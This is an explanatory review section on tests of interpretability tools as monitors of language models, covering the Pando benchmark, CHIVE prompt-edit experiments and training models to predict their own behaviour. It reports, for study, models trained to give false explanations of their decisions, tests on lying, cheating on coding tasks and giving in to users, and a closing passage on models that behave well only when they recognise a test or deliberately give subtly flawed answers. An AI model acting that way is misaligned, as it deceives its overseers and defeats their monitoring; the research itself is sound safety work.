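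*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the work by Jakkli and colleagues, recommends that tests routinely include a run without hidden states and tasks that text inversion cannot solve. The researchers asked an oracle what Qwen was concealing about subjects that Chinese models censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. On some prompts, the oracle revealed more without hidden states than with them. It started as a copy of Qwen, so it already contained the facts, and its training had apparently weakened the censorship.

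Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the oracle's task, giving it the preceding text instead of the hidden states. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they were too unsure of that run to treat it as strong evidence. They argue that if the two performed equally well on every task, an oracle could still help establish whether a particular hidden state contains some piece of information, but it would have no advantage as a monitor over a model that reads the transcript.

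## Recovering planted decision rules

Verbalizers are hard to test because nobody has a full account of what a model's hidden states contain. Researchers can instead train a model to follow a rule they have chosen, then check whether a signal helps an observer recover the rule. They call these models "model organisms." Zhong and colleagues trained 720 of them for Pando, a benchmark that compares several signals on the same models and inputs. Some of the models explain their decisions truthfully, some explain them falsely, and some were not trained to explain them.

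### How Pando works

Each model answers yes or no in one of three settings: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a situation involving an AI system violates policy. Every input gives values for ten fields. Five have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as price.

The planted rule is a decision tree that tests between one and four of the fields. In a tree of depth three, every path tests the same three fields, though not always in the same order, so the tree has seven tests and eight endpoints. Zhong and colleagues chose the fields and the endpoint answers at random, while keeping "yes" as the answer in 40 to 60% of cases. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 100,000 decisions for each rule and kept only models that followed the rule more than 95% of the time. The training inputs used about 1,000 sentence templates and the test inputs used a new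 template, so a model could not succeed by memorising one wording.

The table shows an illustrative input from the policy setting.

| Field | Value | Tested by the true rule | Cited in the false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight level | Low | Yes | No |
| Logging | Off | Yes | No |
| Risk estimate | 90 out of 100 | Yes | No |
| User authorization | Unauthorized | No | Yes |
| Request complexity | 85 out of 100 | No | Yes |
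| User trust score | 22 out of 100 | No | Yes |
| Tool access | Enabled | No | No |
| Deployment phase | Deployment | No | No |
| Conversation turns | 12 | No | No |
| Minutes since last request | 5 | No | No |

The tree first tests the oversight level, which is low, then logging, which is off, and then whether the risk estimate is above 70. It is, so the answer is "yes". A model trained to explain itself truthfully gives these three conditions as its reason. A model trained to explain itself falsely also answers "yes", but it cites the user's authorization, the complexity of the request and the trust score. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect a higher trust score to affect the answer, but the tree never tests it.

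The observer consists of two language models. GPT-5.1 reads ten inputs with the model's answers, sometimes with one signal's output on the same inputs, and writes down a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 other inputs. In one condition, the observer reads the model's own reasons instead of an internal signal. To get these reasons, Zhong and colleagues start the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue for ten tokens.

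One of the car models had a simple rule: buy the car if it is used. For a used 2016 BMW, relevance patching, a method related to gradient attribution, gave the car's condition the highest score (7.85), slightly ahead of its price (6.82). In later layers, the logit lens mostly showed variants of "yes". The SAE features with the largest effects had descriptions such as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". The model had no training in explaining itself, and it added nothing after "yes, because".

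### When asking would have been enough

Zhong and colleagues built Pando to control for the elicitation confounder, where a tool seems to help although asking the model would have been enough. Their limit on how much a signal can add is:

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

- D is the transcript, here the ten inputs and answers.
- V is the model's own explanation.
- W is the output of the internal signal.
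- X is a new input, and Y is the model's answer to it.
- Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has X and the information in brackets.
- I is the conditional mutual information, which is the average amount by which W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X.

If p is the probability of "yes", the uncertainty is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). In an invented example, the transcript and explanation imply a 60% chance that the answer is "yes". The tool then gives one of two equally likely readings. The first raises this chance to 90%, and the second lowers it to 30%. Without the tool, the best strategy is to always predict "yes", which is right 60% of the time. With the tool, the best strategy is to predict "yes" after the first reading and "no" after the second, which is right 80% of the time, an uplift of 20 percentage points.

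The uncertainty starts at 0.673 and falls to 0.325 after one reading and 0.611 after the other, an average of 0.468. The mutual information is the drop from 0.673 to 0.468, or 0.205, so the bound is √(0.205/2) = 0.32, or 32 points. The proof uses the average shift in the probability of "yes", which is 30 points here. The uplift can't exceed this shift, and Pinsker's inequality shows that the shift can't exceed the bound.

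If the model's explanation already determines the answer, W adds no information and the bound is zero. But the bound applies only to an ideal predictor. A signal that contains no new information can still help a real observer notice a pattern they missed in the transcript.

### Relevance patching and circuit tracing

For plain gradient attribution, Pando uses the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the output score and adds up the attribution scores of the tokens in each field.

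Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced relevance patching as a cheap approximation to activation patching. Activation patching runs a model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measures how the output changes. This tests cause and effect directly, but it takes a separate run for every component. A faster method estimates the effect from a gradient:

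estimated effect = (activation in second run − activation in first run) · gradient

Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a coefficient computed by treating some parts of the network as constants. These include the attention weights, the divisor in the normalisation step, and part of the activation function (the non-linear function in a feedforward layer).

The activation function f(x) = x·Φ(x), used in many models, shows why this can help. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. At x = −0.75, the gradient of f is only 0.0008. If the second prompt raises x by 2.75, to 2, then f rises by 2.12, but the gradient method estimates a change of 2.75 × 0.0008 = 0.002. Relevance patching treats Φ(−0.75) = 0.227 as a constant and estimates 2.75 × 0.227 = 0.62. This is still much too low, but the component no longer appears to have no effect.

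Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both approximations on sentences in which a model must identify who received an object. For the feedforward outputs of GPT-2 Large, relevance patching correlated with activation patching at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for the gradient method. It also did better on the other seven models. Pando has no second prompt to copy from, so Zhong and colleagues use the relevance coefficients alone, in place of the gradients.

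Circuit tracing tries to map the steps between input and output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace a model's feedforward layers with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to imitate what a layer does to its input instead of reconstructing a hidden state. The method then draws a graph for a single prompt, with nodes for the input tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the strength of the link from node s to node t as

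Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection on that prompt. A feature with an activation of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 would therefore contribute 2 to the next node. These graphs are very large. Pando gives the observer a text version with only the features relevant to the ten fields, cut off at about 200,000 tokens.

### What helped the observer

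The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on new inputs, averaged over 240 models in each column. The 90% interval for each figure extends about two percentage points either way.

| Observer's information | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| + model's own reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| + relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
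| + gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| + SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| + logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| + similarity to input vectors | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| + circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote of matching trees, no language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| Most similar example, no language model | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |

The middle column shows the elicitation confounder. Compared with the ten examples alone, relevance patching gave an uplift of 6.4 points, but the model's own reasons gave 8.8. These reasons did not bring accuracy close to 100%, probably because each covers only one route through the tree and stops after ten tokens. No observer had both the reasons and an internal signal, so the comparison doesn't measure what relevance patching would add to a truthful explanation.

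When the models had no explanation training, relevance patching added 4.7 points and gradients added 2.9. With false explanations, they added 3.7 and 2.6. Even if we treat the rows as separate samples, the 90% interval for the gain from relevance patching extends about 3.1 points either way, so it excludes zero in every column. The intervals for the smaller gains from gradients would include zero. A paired analysis would probably be more precise, since every observer saw the same models and inputs.

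The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing produced no clear gain in any column. Circuit tracing scored 2.3 points below the examples alone for the truthful models. Zhong and colleagues tried four other ways of selecting SAE features, and none made much difference.

The vote of matching trees is a strong surface baseline. This program generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with any of the ten examples, and takes a vote of the rest. Without access to the model's internals, it came within 2.6 points of relevance patching in the first column and within 0.2 points in the last. The program had an unfair advantage because it searched only trees, while GPT-5.1 was not told that the rule was a tree. Its result still shows that GPT-5.1 had not used all the information in the examples, so part of the uplift from relevance patching could have come from helping GPT-5.1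 use the examples better.

### Naming the right fields

The evidence for relevance patching is stronger when the test is which fields the rule uses. Zhong and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of named fields that matter) and recall (the share of fields that matter that the observer named):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one run, the true rule depended on colour, horsepower and drivetrain, but the observer's rule used only colour and drivetrain. It had 100% precision and 67% recall, for an F1 of 80%, and its predictions were 75% accurate.

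For models without explanation training, relevance patching raised the average F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. The vote of matching trees reached 68.0%, so better use of the examples could explain only part of this gain. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing scored between 60.2% and 63.2%. With false explanations, the model's own reasons lowered F1 from 64.2% to 56.2%, because the observer tended to name the fields mentioned in those reasons.

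The next table shows how the results changed with the depth of the tree, again for models without explanation training.

| Depth | Accuracy, examples only | Accuracy, relevance patching | F1, examples only | F1, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 | 96.6 | 92.5 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 90.4 | 75.5 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 70.9 | 44.5 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 34.0 | 56.7 |

At depth four, relevance patching improved F1 by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6. Knowing the four fields isn't enough to predict the answers, because the tree has 15 tests and 16 endpoints, and ten examples can reach at most ten of those endpoints. At this depth, copying the answer of the most similar example was 59.0% accurate, which is better than GPT-5.1 with the examples alone.

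Relevance patching helped more when there were fewer examples. With three, it added about ten points for models with false explanations or no explanation training. This gain shrank as the number of examples rose to 50, but the ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

### Which field is present and which field matters

Zhong and colleagues then investigated why most signals failed. They took 80 car models and turned each signal into a score for each field on each input. For relevance patching, for example, a field's score was the total score of its tokens. For the logit lens, it was the score of the field's name, such as "brand", as a possible next token.

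A useful score should be high when the rule uses a field and low when it doesn't. Relevance patching gave the brand an average score of 10.2 in models whose rule used it and 3.0 in the others. The corresponding logit-lens scores were −9.5 and −9.9 for the brand, and −0.9 and −1.7 for the price. The logit-lens scores therefore depended mainly on which field was scored, and hardly at all on whether the rule used it.

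The variance analysis measures this over the five two-valued fields. It calculates how much of the variation in the scores is explained by which field it is, how much more by the field's value, and how much more by whether the field is in the rule.

| Signal | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
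| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, strongest | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE features, weighted towards rare ones | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Across all ten fields, relevance patching scores had an average AUROC of 0.90 for predicting whether a field was in the rule, and gradient scores had an average of 0.85. The logit lens and every version of the SAE scores had 0.50 or 0.51, no better than guessing.

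Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients follow the decision, while the other signals mostly reflect the model's representation of the task. Their conclusion about gradients is well supported and unsurprising, since a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the input.

The conclusion about SAEs is less certain because the analysis counts a feature towards a field only if the feature's description mentions that field. The features ranked by gradient almost never had such descriptions, averaging fewer than one mention per field. Some of these features may have responded to fields in the rule even though their descriptions didn't mention cars. But the observer could rely only on the descriptions, so these features didn't help it even if they did respond to those fields.

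### An automated search for a better method

Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, improve the observer's method to test whether better engineering would change the result. The agent ran 78 experiments over about 25.5 hours, using about $600 of language model calls. It started with gradients and the model's own reasons and developed its method on car models without explanation training.

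| Test models | Accuracy, relevance patching | Accuracy, final method | F1, relevance patching | F1, final method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models, no explanation training | 80.7 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 85.0 |
| Film and policy models, no explanation training | 79.2 | 80.6 | 77.5 | 80.5 |
| False explanations | 78.7 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 |

Accuracy rose by one or two points, which is mostly within the margin of error. Switching from gradients to relevance patching was one of the earliest improvements. Several later improvements did not involve internal signals. For example, the agent added a program that searched the ten examples for simple rules about the highest-scoring fields, and told GPT-5.1 to start with one or two fields. The agent also tried SAE features, attention weights, probes and the logit lens, but discarded them all.

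On a quick test with four models, the same code scored 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in another, so the agent switched to a test with 40 models. The agent also proposed changing field values to see how the model responded, but the researchers told it that the rules allowed only the existing inputs. Its failure to find a better signal is therefore evidence about these tools under these conditions, not about every use of a model's internals.

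### What the fixed inputs leave out

The rule against new inputs also affects how we should interpret the main result. Anyone who can run a model can change one of the ten fields at a time and see whether the answer changes. This would reveal which fields matter for a given input, without access to internals. Pando does not include this surface baseline. Relevance patching therefore gave the observer information missing from a fixed transcript, but more queries could have revealed the same fields, so this information need not be privileged. The practical advantage of relevance patching may be that it needs fewer queries, which would fit the larger gains with three examples. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the observer choose its own inputs as a next step.

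The other signals failed, but the SAEs and transcoders were trained on the original Gemma model, and nobody adapted them or the logit lens to the fine-tuned models. One of the benchmark's creators explains in a personal recap, *Pando: a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, that this was partly to save money and partly because training SAEs on relevant data might have given them extra examples of the rule. An auditor who adapted these tools might get more from them.

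### Repeating the test on retrained models

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reran nine of Pando's methods on 80 of the car models. They also trained a second model for each of the 80 rules, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The original training had reduced the models' chat quality to about 86% of the base model's score, and the new training reduced it less.

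The logit lens tended to become more useful in the models whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most. In one pair with a depth-three rule, accuracy with the logit lens rose from 56% in the original model to 76% in the retrained one. The rule usually rejected BMWs. On six inputs where it did so, "BMW" appeared among the lens's top ten words 64 times across all layers in the retrained model and 13 times in the original. Pando's variance analysis would have missed this because it scored the field's name, "brand", and not "BMW".

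Wang and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate the pattern, and a correlation across models doesn't establish that the logit lens would beat the ten examples on average. But one of Pando's own checks also suggests that its logit lens result depends on the training. When Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training data, the observer was 82.8% accurate with the logit lens and 78.4% with the examples alone. That check covered only 60 models, so the difference could be due to chance, and mixing in chat data instead produced no such gain. Szablewski and colleagues likewise found that models that learned the behaviour during ordinary post-training were often harder to interpret than those fine-tuned on it afterwards, as Pando's were. They did not test gradients or relevance patching.

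The rerun also found that individual scores can be unreliable. On one depth-three model, five runs with relevance patching gave accuracies of 47, 57, 76, 77 and 87%, and none recovered the full rule. Averages over 240 models are much more reliable, but a single audit could easily mislead. Some rules were also simpler than their depth implied. For instance, a tree's last test has no effect if both outcomes lead to the same answer. For ten of the 20 depth-two rules, a single field was enough to reproduce the rule's answers on all 100 inputs.

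This hidden simplicity created a misleading correlation. Among the original models, the more capable ones seemed easier to audit with almost every tool. The same was true for the observer that had only the ten examples, which could not have benefited from a more capable model because it saw only correct yes/no answers. Wang and colleagues traced the pattern to the rules, since simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage to a model during training. Without the examples-only baseline, the correlation would have looked like evidence that the tools work better on more capable models.

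### How far the rules resemble real decisions

All of these models have 2 billion parameters and follow short rules about labelled facts. The personal recap argues that the negative results deserve more trust than the positive ones, because a method that fails under such clean conditions is unlikely to succeed under harder ones. That argument is reasonable for tools used as they were in Pando, although the results on retrained models show that artificial training can also put a tool at a disadvantage.

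The gains from gradients may be harder to reproduce elsewhere because each field in Pando corresponds to a few tokens. Adding up the scores for "$50,000" gives a sensible measure of how much the price matters. But if a model refuses a request because of its overall tone, or because of two remarks that are harmless separately, there may be no small group of tokens whose scores reveal the reason.

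## Predicting how prompt edits change natural behaviour

Zhong and colleagues knew what determined each answer in Pando because they had planted the rules themselves. The causes of a model's ordinary mistakes and oddities aren't known in advance, so a similar test on natural behaviour has to begin by finding them. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen and colleagues did this with an automated procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which edits a prompt, collects new replies and measures whether the behaviour has become more or less common. They then tested whether three tools that read hidden states helped an observer predict the effects of the edits.

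### From an odd reply to a measured cause

CHIVE has four steps: sample, screen, investigate and verify. In the sampling step, the target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which computes

floor(r × max) + min

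where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and floor rounds down to a whole number. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part can be anything from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 replies contained this kind of error.

In the screening step, Claude Opus 4.6 reads all 30 replies and rates how unexpected the behaviour is. It keeps behaviours that score at least 3 out of 5 and occur in at least 30% of replies. It also writes a yes/no question to detect the behaviour in a single reply, here whether the reply puts the top of the range at or near max. The question stays fixed so that rates measured after different edits are comparable.

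Next, an Opus agent investigates. It edits the prompt, collects 30 new replies and has another model answer the fixed question for each one. It usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments, including some meant to rule out rival explanations. For randomNum, the results included these:

| Edit to the prompt | Replies with the error | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – |
| Both parameters renamed, to "a" and "b" | 3% | −83 |
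| Only "min" renamed | 7% | −80 |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% | −70 |
| Renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% | −67 |
| Gemma told to look for bugs | 43% | −43 |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% | −30 |
| Comment added to explain the parameters | 73% | −13 |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% | +7 |

Gemma usually traced the arithmetic correctly but then contradicted it in the summary. The names "max" and "min" together suggest a range, and the error nearly disappeared when the agent replaced them with neutral names.

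In the last step, a judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. For the evaluation data, Karvonen and colleagues kept only investigations that averaged at least 8 across five of these scores. Each investigation cost about $1.90 in calls to Opus.

Only the measured rates count as ground-truth labels, because many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. For example, the randomNum report lists as refuted the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs in order to be helpful, although telling Gemma to look for bugs halved the error rate.

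### True and false claims

Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would raise or lower the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 points. The claim is true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Edits with changes in between give no claim, so fewer labels depend on sampling noise. In the table, the first four edits would give true claims, the next two would give none, and the last two would give false ones.

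Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims. A language model writes the description of each edit without knowing its effect, so the wording can't reveal whether the claim is true. The false claims are not easy to spot, since the investigating agent thought each edit was promising enough to try.

Three filters then remove claims that nobody could reasonably predict. One removes behaviours without a concrete cause, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after trivial rewording. Another has a separate agent redo the described edit and check that the result repeats. The last removes edits that accidentally changed more than one thing. For Gemma, filtering and balancing the labels reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294, of which 682 were true. The main result was the same on the unfiltered set.

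### The transcript against the tools

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads a transcript and a claim and gives the probability that the claim is true. With a tool, it can also query Gemma's hidden states up to five times before answering. It can ask an activation oracle about a stretch of text, get a natural-language autoencoder's (NLA's) descriptions of up to 32 tokens per call, or see the 15 most active SAE features at each of up to 32 tokens. It can't edit the prompt or the hidden states, because that would amount to running the experiment it is trying to predict.

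The table gives AUROCs for Opus and for two predictors from other companies.

| Predictor | Transcript only | + activation oracle | + NLA | + SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Claude models had both built the claims and predicted them, but the results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini make it unlikely that this caused the tie.

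Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to find a setting that worked, and had reason to, since all four had helped develop activation oracles and three had worked on NLAs. Allowing 2, 5 or 10 calls, or 16, 32 or 64 tokens per call, changed Opus's AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. The paper reports the NLA's deficit at the standard setting as 0.006 in one place and 0.012 in another, so differences of this size mean little. Giving Opus the NLA's description of every token in short transcripts didn't help, and neither did leaving Claude Fable 5, a newer model, to improve the prompts and settings overnight.

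The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. When Qwen wrote out its reasoning before answering, a predictor that saw only the transcript had an AUROC of 0.87, and the tools still added nothing. To check that the task had not become too easy, the researchers looked only at claims where this predictor was unsure. Its AUROC there was 0.78, and again no tool beat it. There seems to be room for improvement, but nobody knows how much, because some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

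### Why the readings did not help

To find out why, Karvonen and colleagues had language models judge the NLA's descriptions for 479 true and 473 false claims. The descriptions almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Only 3 of the true claims (0.6%) had a description that explicitly stated that one caused the other. Searching the descriptions of every token raised this figure only to 1.2%, so Opus's choice of tokens was not the main problem.

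Vaguer clues were more common. At least one description supported the proposed cause for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The clues therefore contained some information, but the transcript already contained nearly all of it. Used alone, they predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on the same claims. Adding them to that predictor raised its AUROC by 0.001.

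The tools did change Opus's answers, mostly towards "this edit has no effect". With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, a loss of about two points overall. But this bias can't fully explain the tie, because AUROC depends only on how a predictor ranks the claims, and lowering every probability by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged. If the descriptions had also contained useful information, the AUROC should have gone up.

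Two cases from earlier runs show how the gains and losses arose. In one, Gemma recommended MiniLM as the best small model for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot would have to answer in natural language. The predictor first used the transcript to estimate a 50% chance that this would change the recommendation. None of the NLA's descriptions mentioned whether MiniLM could generate text, so the predictor then concluded that the reminder would make no difference and lowered its estimate to 25%. The recommendation stayed the same.

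In the other case, a user asked about the goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which is the name of a famous streamer but was also the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The predictor found that "xqc" appeared nowhere else and gave a 56% chance that changing the default would matter. With the NLA, whose descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, it gave only 32%. Changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

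The NLA lowered the prediction in both cases, so the success with MiniLM may owe something to the general bias towards "no effect".

### Suggesting a cause and confirming it

People often defend these tools as a way to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then check by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs for this purpose and give case studies from audits of Claude models. Karvonen and colleagues asked whether anyone would have needed an NLA to think of the same hypotheses. They described four of the behaviours to two models and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses at the cause. Both models had finished training before the NLA paper came out.

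| Behaviour | Cause reported in the NLA paper | Opus 4.1: right on first guess / in first three | Opus 4.5: right on first guess / in first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering an English prompt in Russian | Training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Reporting the right answer when a tool returned a wrong one | The model had already worked out the answer | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
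| Completing a rhyming couplet | The model had a rhyme in mind before the second line | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer after reasoning to the right one | The model had memorised the wrong answer | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

This is a small test, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so their wording may have helped. The result still undercuts the claim that the hypotheses were hard to find. Karvonen and colleagues expect a leading model could nearly always produce a roughly correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, the harder problem is telling which guess is right, which the CHIVE claims also test.

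The NLAs helped with that problem in some of the case studies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which Claude Opus 4.6 switched languages. The language of the eventual reply appeared in the NLA's descriptions well before the model used it, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared. This made a last-minute slip a less likely explanation and prompted a search that found the faulty training data. The evidence that this data existed came from the search rather than the NLA.

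Suggesting hypotheses is also more valuable before anyone has identified a behaviour to explain. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools may be useful for scanning many transcripts for anything unusual, or for finding hidden behaviours a model has learned.

### Asking the model instead

Using a model's own explanation takes fewer resources than any of the three tools. In the experiments by Mayne and colleagues described in the opening section, these explanations raised observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The normalised gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on predicting diabetes.

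The explanations could also mislead. Depending on the model, 6 to 15% of them led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

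CHIVE gave a less favourable result. Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to explain their own unexpected behaviours. They gave the explanations to five observer models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, but the explanations did not help any of them predict the effects of prompt edits.

The two findings are compatible. Mayne and colleagues used short profiles with a few attributes, such as a patient's age and cholesterol, and changed at most two of them. An explanation that names the decisive attribute answers the observer's question almost directly. The behaviours in CHIVE are often mistakes on long prompts, and the screening step selects those that seem strange. A model that misreads a function because of its parameter names probably can't report that cause.

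*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that self-explanations reflect real introspection. It also questions the tests, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. To estimate the effect of this randomness, Mayne and colleagues calculated the normalised gain of an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer. It was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 35.6% and 34.9% for the real observers. Randomness therefore accounts for some of the shortfall, but not most of it. CHIVE is less affected because it measures rates over many replies.

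### Training models to predict themselves

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen on roughly 40,000. Opus had investigated the smaller model, but the larger one had investigated itself, so it could not have been learning only from a more capable investigator.

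The models then had to predict whether removing a hint from a prompt would change their answer, a task they had not been trained on. In some prompts, the hint was the user's opinion, added after a post from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training, it identified 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, with 9% false alarms. Opus 4.8, reading the same transcripts, identified 67% with 12% false alarms. The larger Qwen ranked the cases much better after training but still predicted a change too rarely, and identified only 11%.

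On new CHIVE claims, both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus. On the unfiltered claims, they did slightly better than Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033. Training therefore brought an 8-billion-parameter model up to the level of the much more capable Opus, but not clearly beyond it. Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

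A model trained to predict its own behaviour might draw on privileged information about itself, or it might only learn its tendencies from the training examples. To test which, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical claims about Qwen, then trained both on identical claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did, so there was no sign of privileged information.

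Li and colleagues had found such an advantage with the same two models when the task was to predict the effect of removing a hint. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or a model may have to learn its general habits before it can learn anything from its internals. With behaviours as varied as CHIVE's, 24,000 examples may not have been enough to learn those habits.

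*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a follow-up from November, reopened the question. Researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate role, called the observer. On tests that included lying, cheating on coding tasks and giving in to a user's opinion, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907. GLM-5.3, another company's model, reached 0.828 by reading the transcripts, and an activation oracle reached 0.796. Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen reached only 0.684 and 0.647. The paper treats this gap as evidence of privileged access.

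The gap is large, but those two models did much worse than GLM-5.3, which had no training on Qwen's behaviour, so they may just have been poor monitors or have responded badly to the training. This is less likely to explain the CHIVE comparison, which used two models of similar size and tested them in both directions. CHIVE-style questions contributed little to the 0.907. The researchers used them only in a second stage of training, and the observer had already scored 0.904 after the first. In the second stage, the observer learned to reason before answering, and its score when reasoning rose from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3's.

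Activation oracles did best in a different test, from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*. The monitor was given only the prompt and answered multiple-choice questions about the reply Qwen would give. The oracle was right 71% of the time, compared with 63% for the observer and 48% for GLM-5.3. The oracle had been trained partly to predict Qwen's behaviour, and GLM-5.3 had not. But a different model trained on such predictions, without access to Qwen's internals, scored only 43%. These results are good evidence that hidden states contain information about a reply before the reply is visible, whereas in CHIVE the predictor could already read the reply.

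### What the result means for audits

The three tools had all helped in earlier audits of models with hidden behaviours, which the next section covers. Karvonen and colleagues think they helped there because narrow training leaves something in the hidden states that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as a secret word, and an auditor can look for whatever is out of place. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out in a reading.

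The result covers only tools that read activations. Causal relations may be in the weights, in the connections between features, or in activations but missed by current tools. Gradient attribution, which helped in Pando, is an obvious candidate for a CHIVE test, although it comes close to simulating the edit. The NLAs tested in CHIVE described a single hidden state at a time, but Bazzani and Mossing have since modified the training so that NLAs can combine hidden states from several layers and positions.

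In a comment on the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Samuel Marks, who supervised the project, called the test fair and reported becoming less confident in the tools because of it. In one example, a model asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 always picked *Phineas and Ferb*. Its written reasoning cited the show's popularity, but moving the show from first to last on the list reduced how often the model picked it from 30 out of 30 replies to 4. Marks thought a tool could have revealed that the model was responding to list position. A reader replied that the model might simply have learned the habit of putting the best show first, which would leave little for a tool to detect.

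Marks also argued that the case for reading internals is strongest when researchers can't learn the answer from behaviour. Suppose a model refrains from harming someone because it recognises, without saying so, that it is being tested. Researchers would ideally make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model still refrains, but it is very hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could, for example, kill a person. Another case is a model that deliberately gives answers with subtle flaws that no human expert can find. In CHIVE, by contrast, every claim comes from a prompt edit that somebody was able to make.

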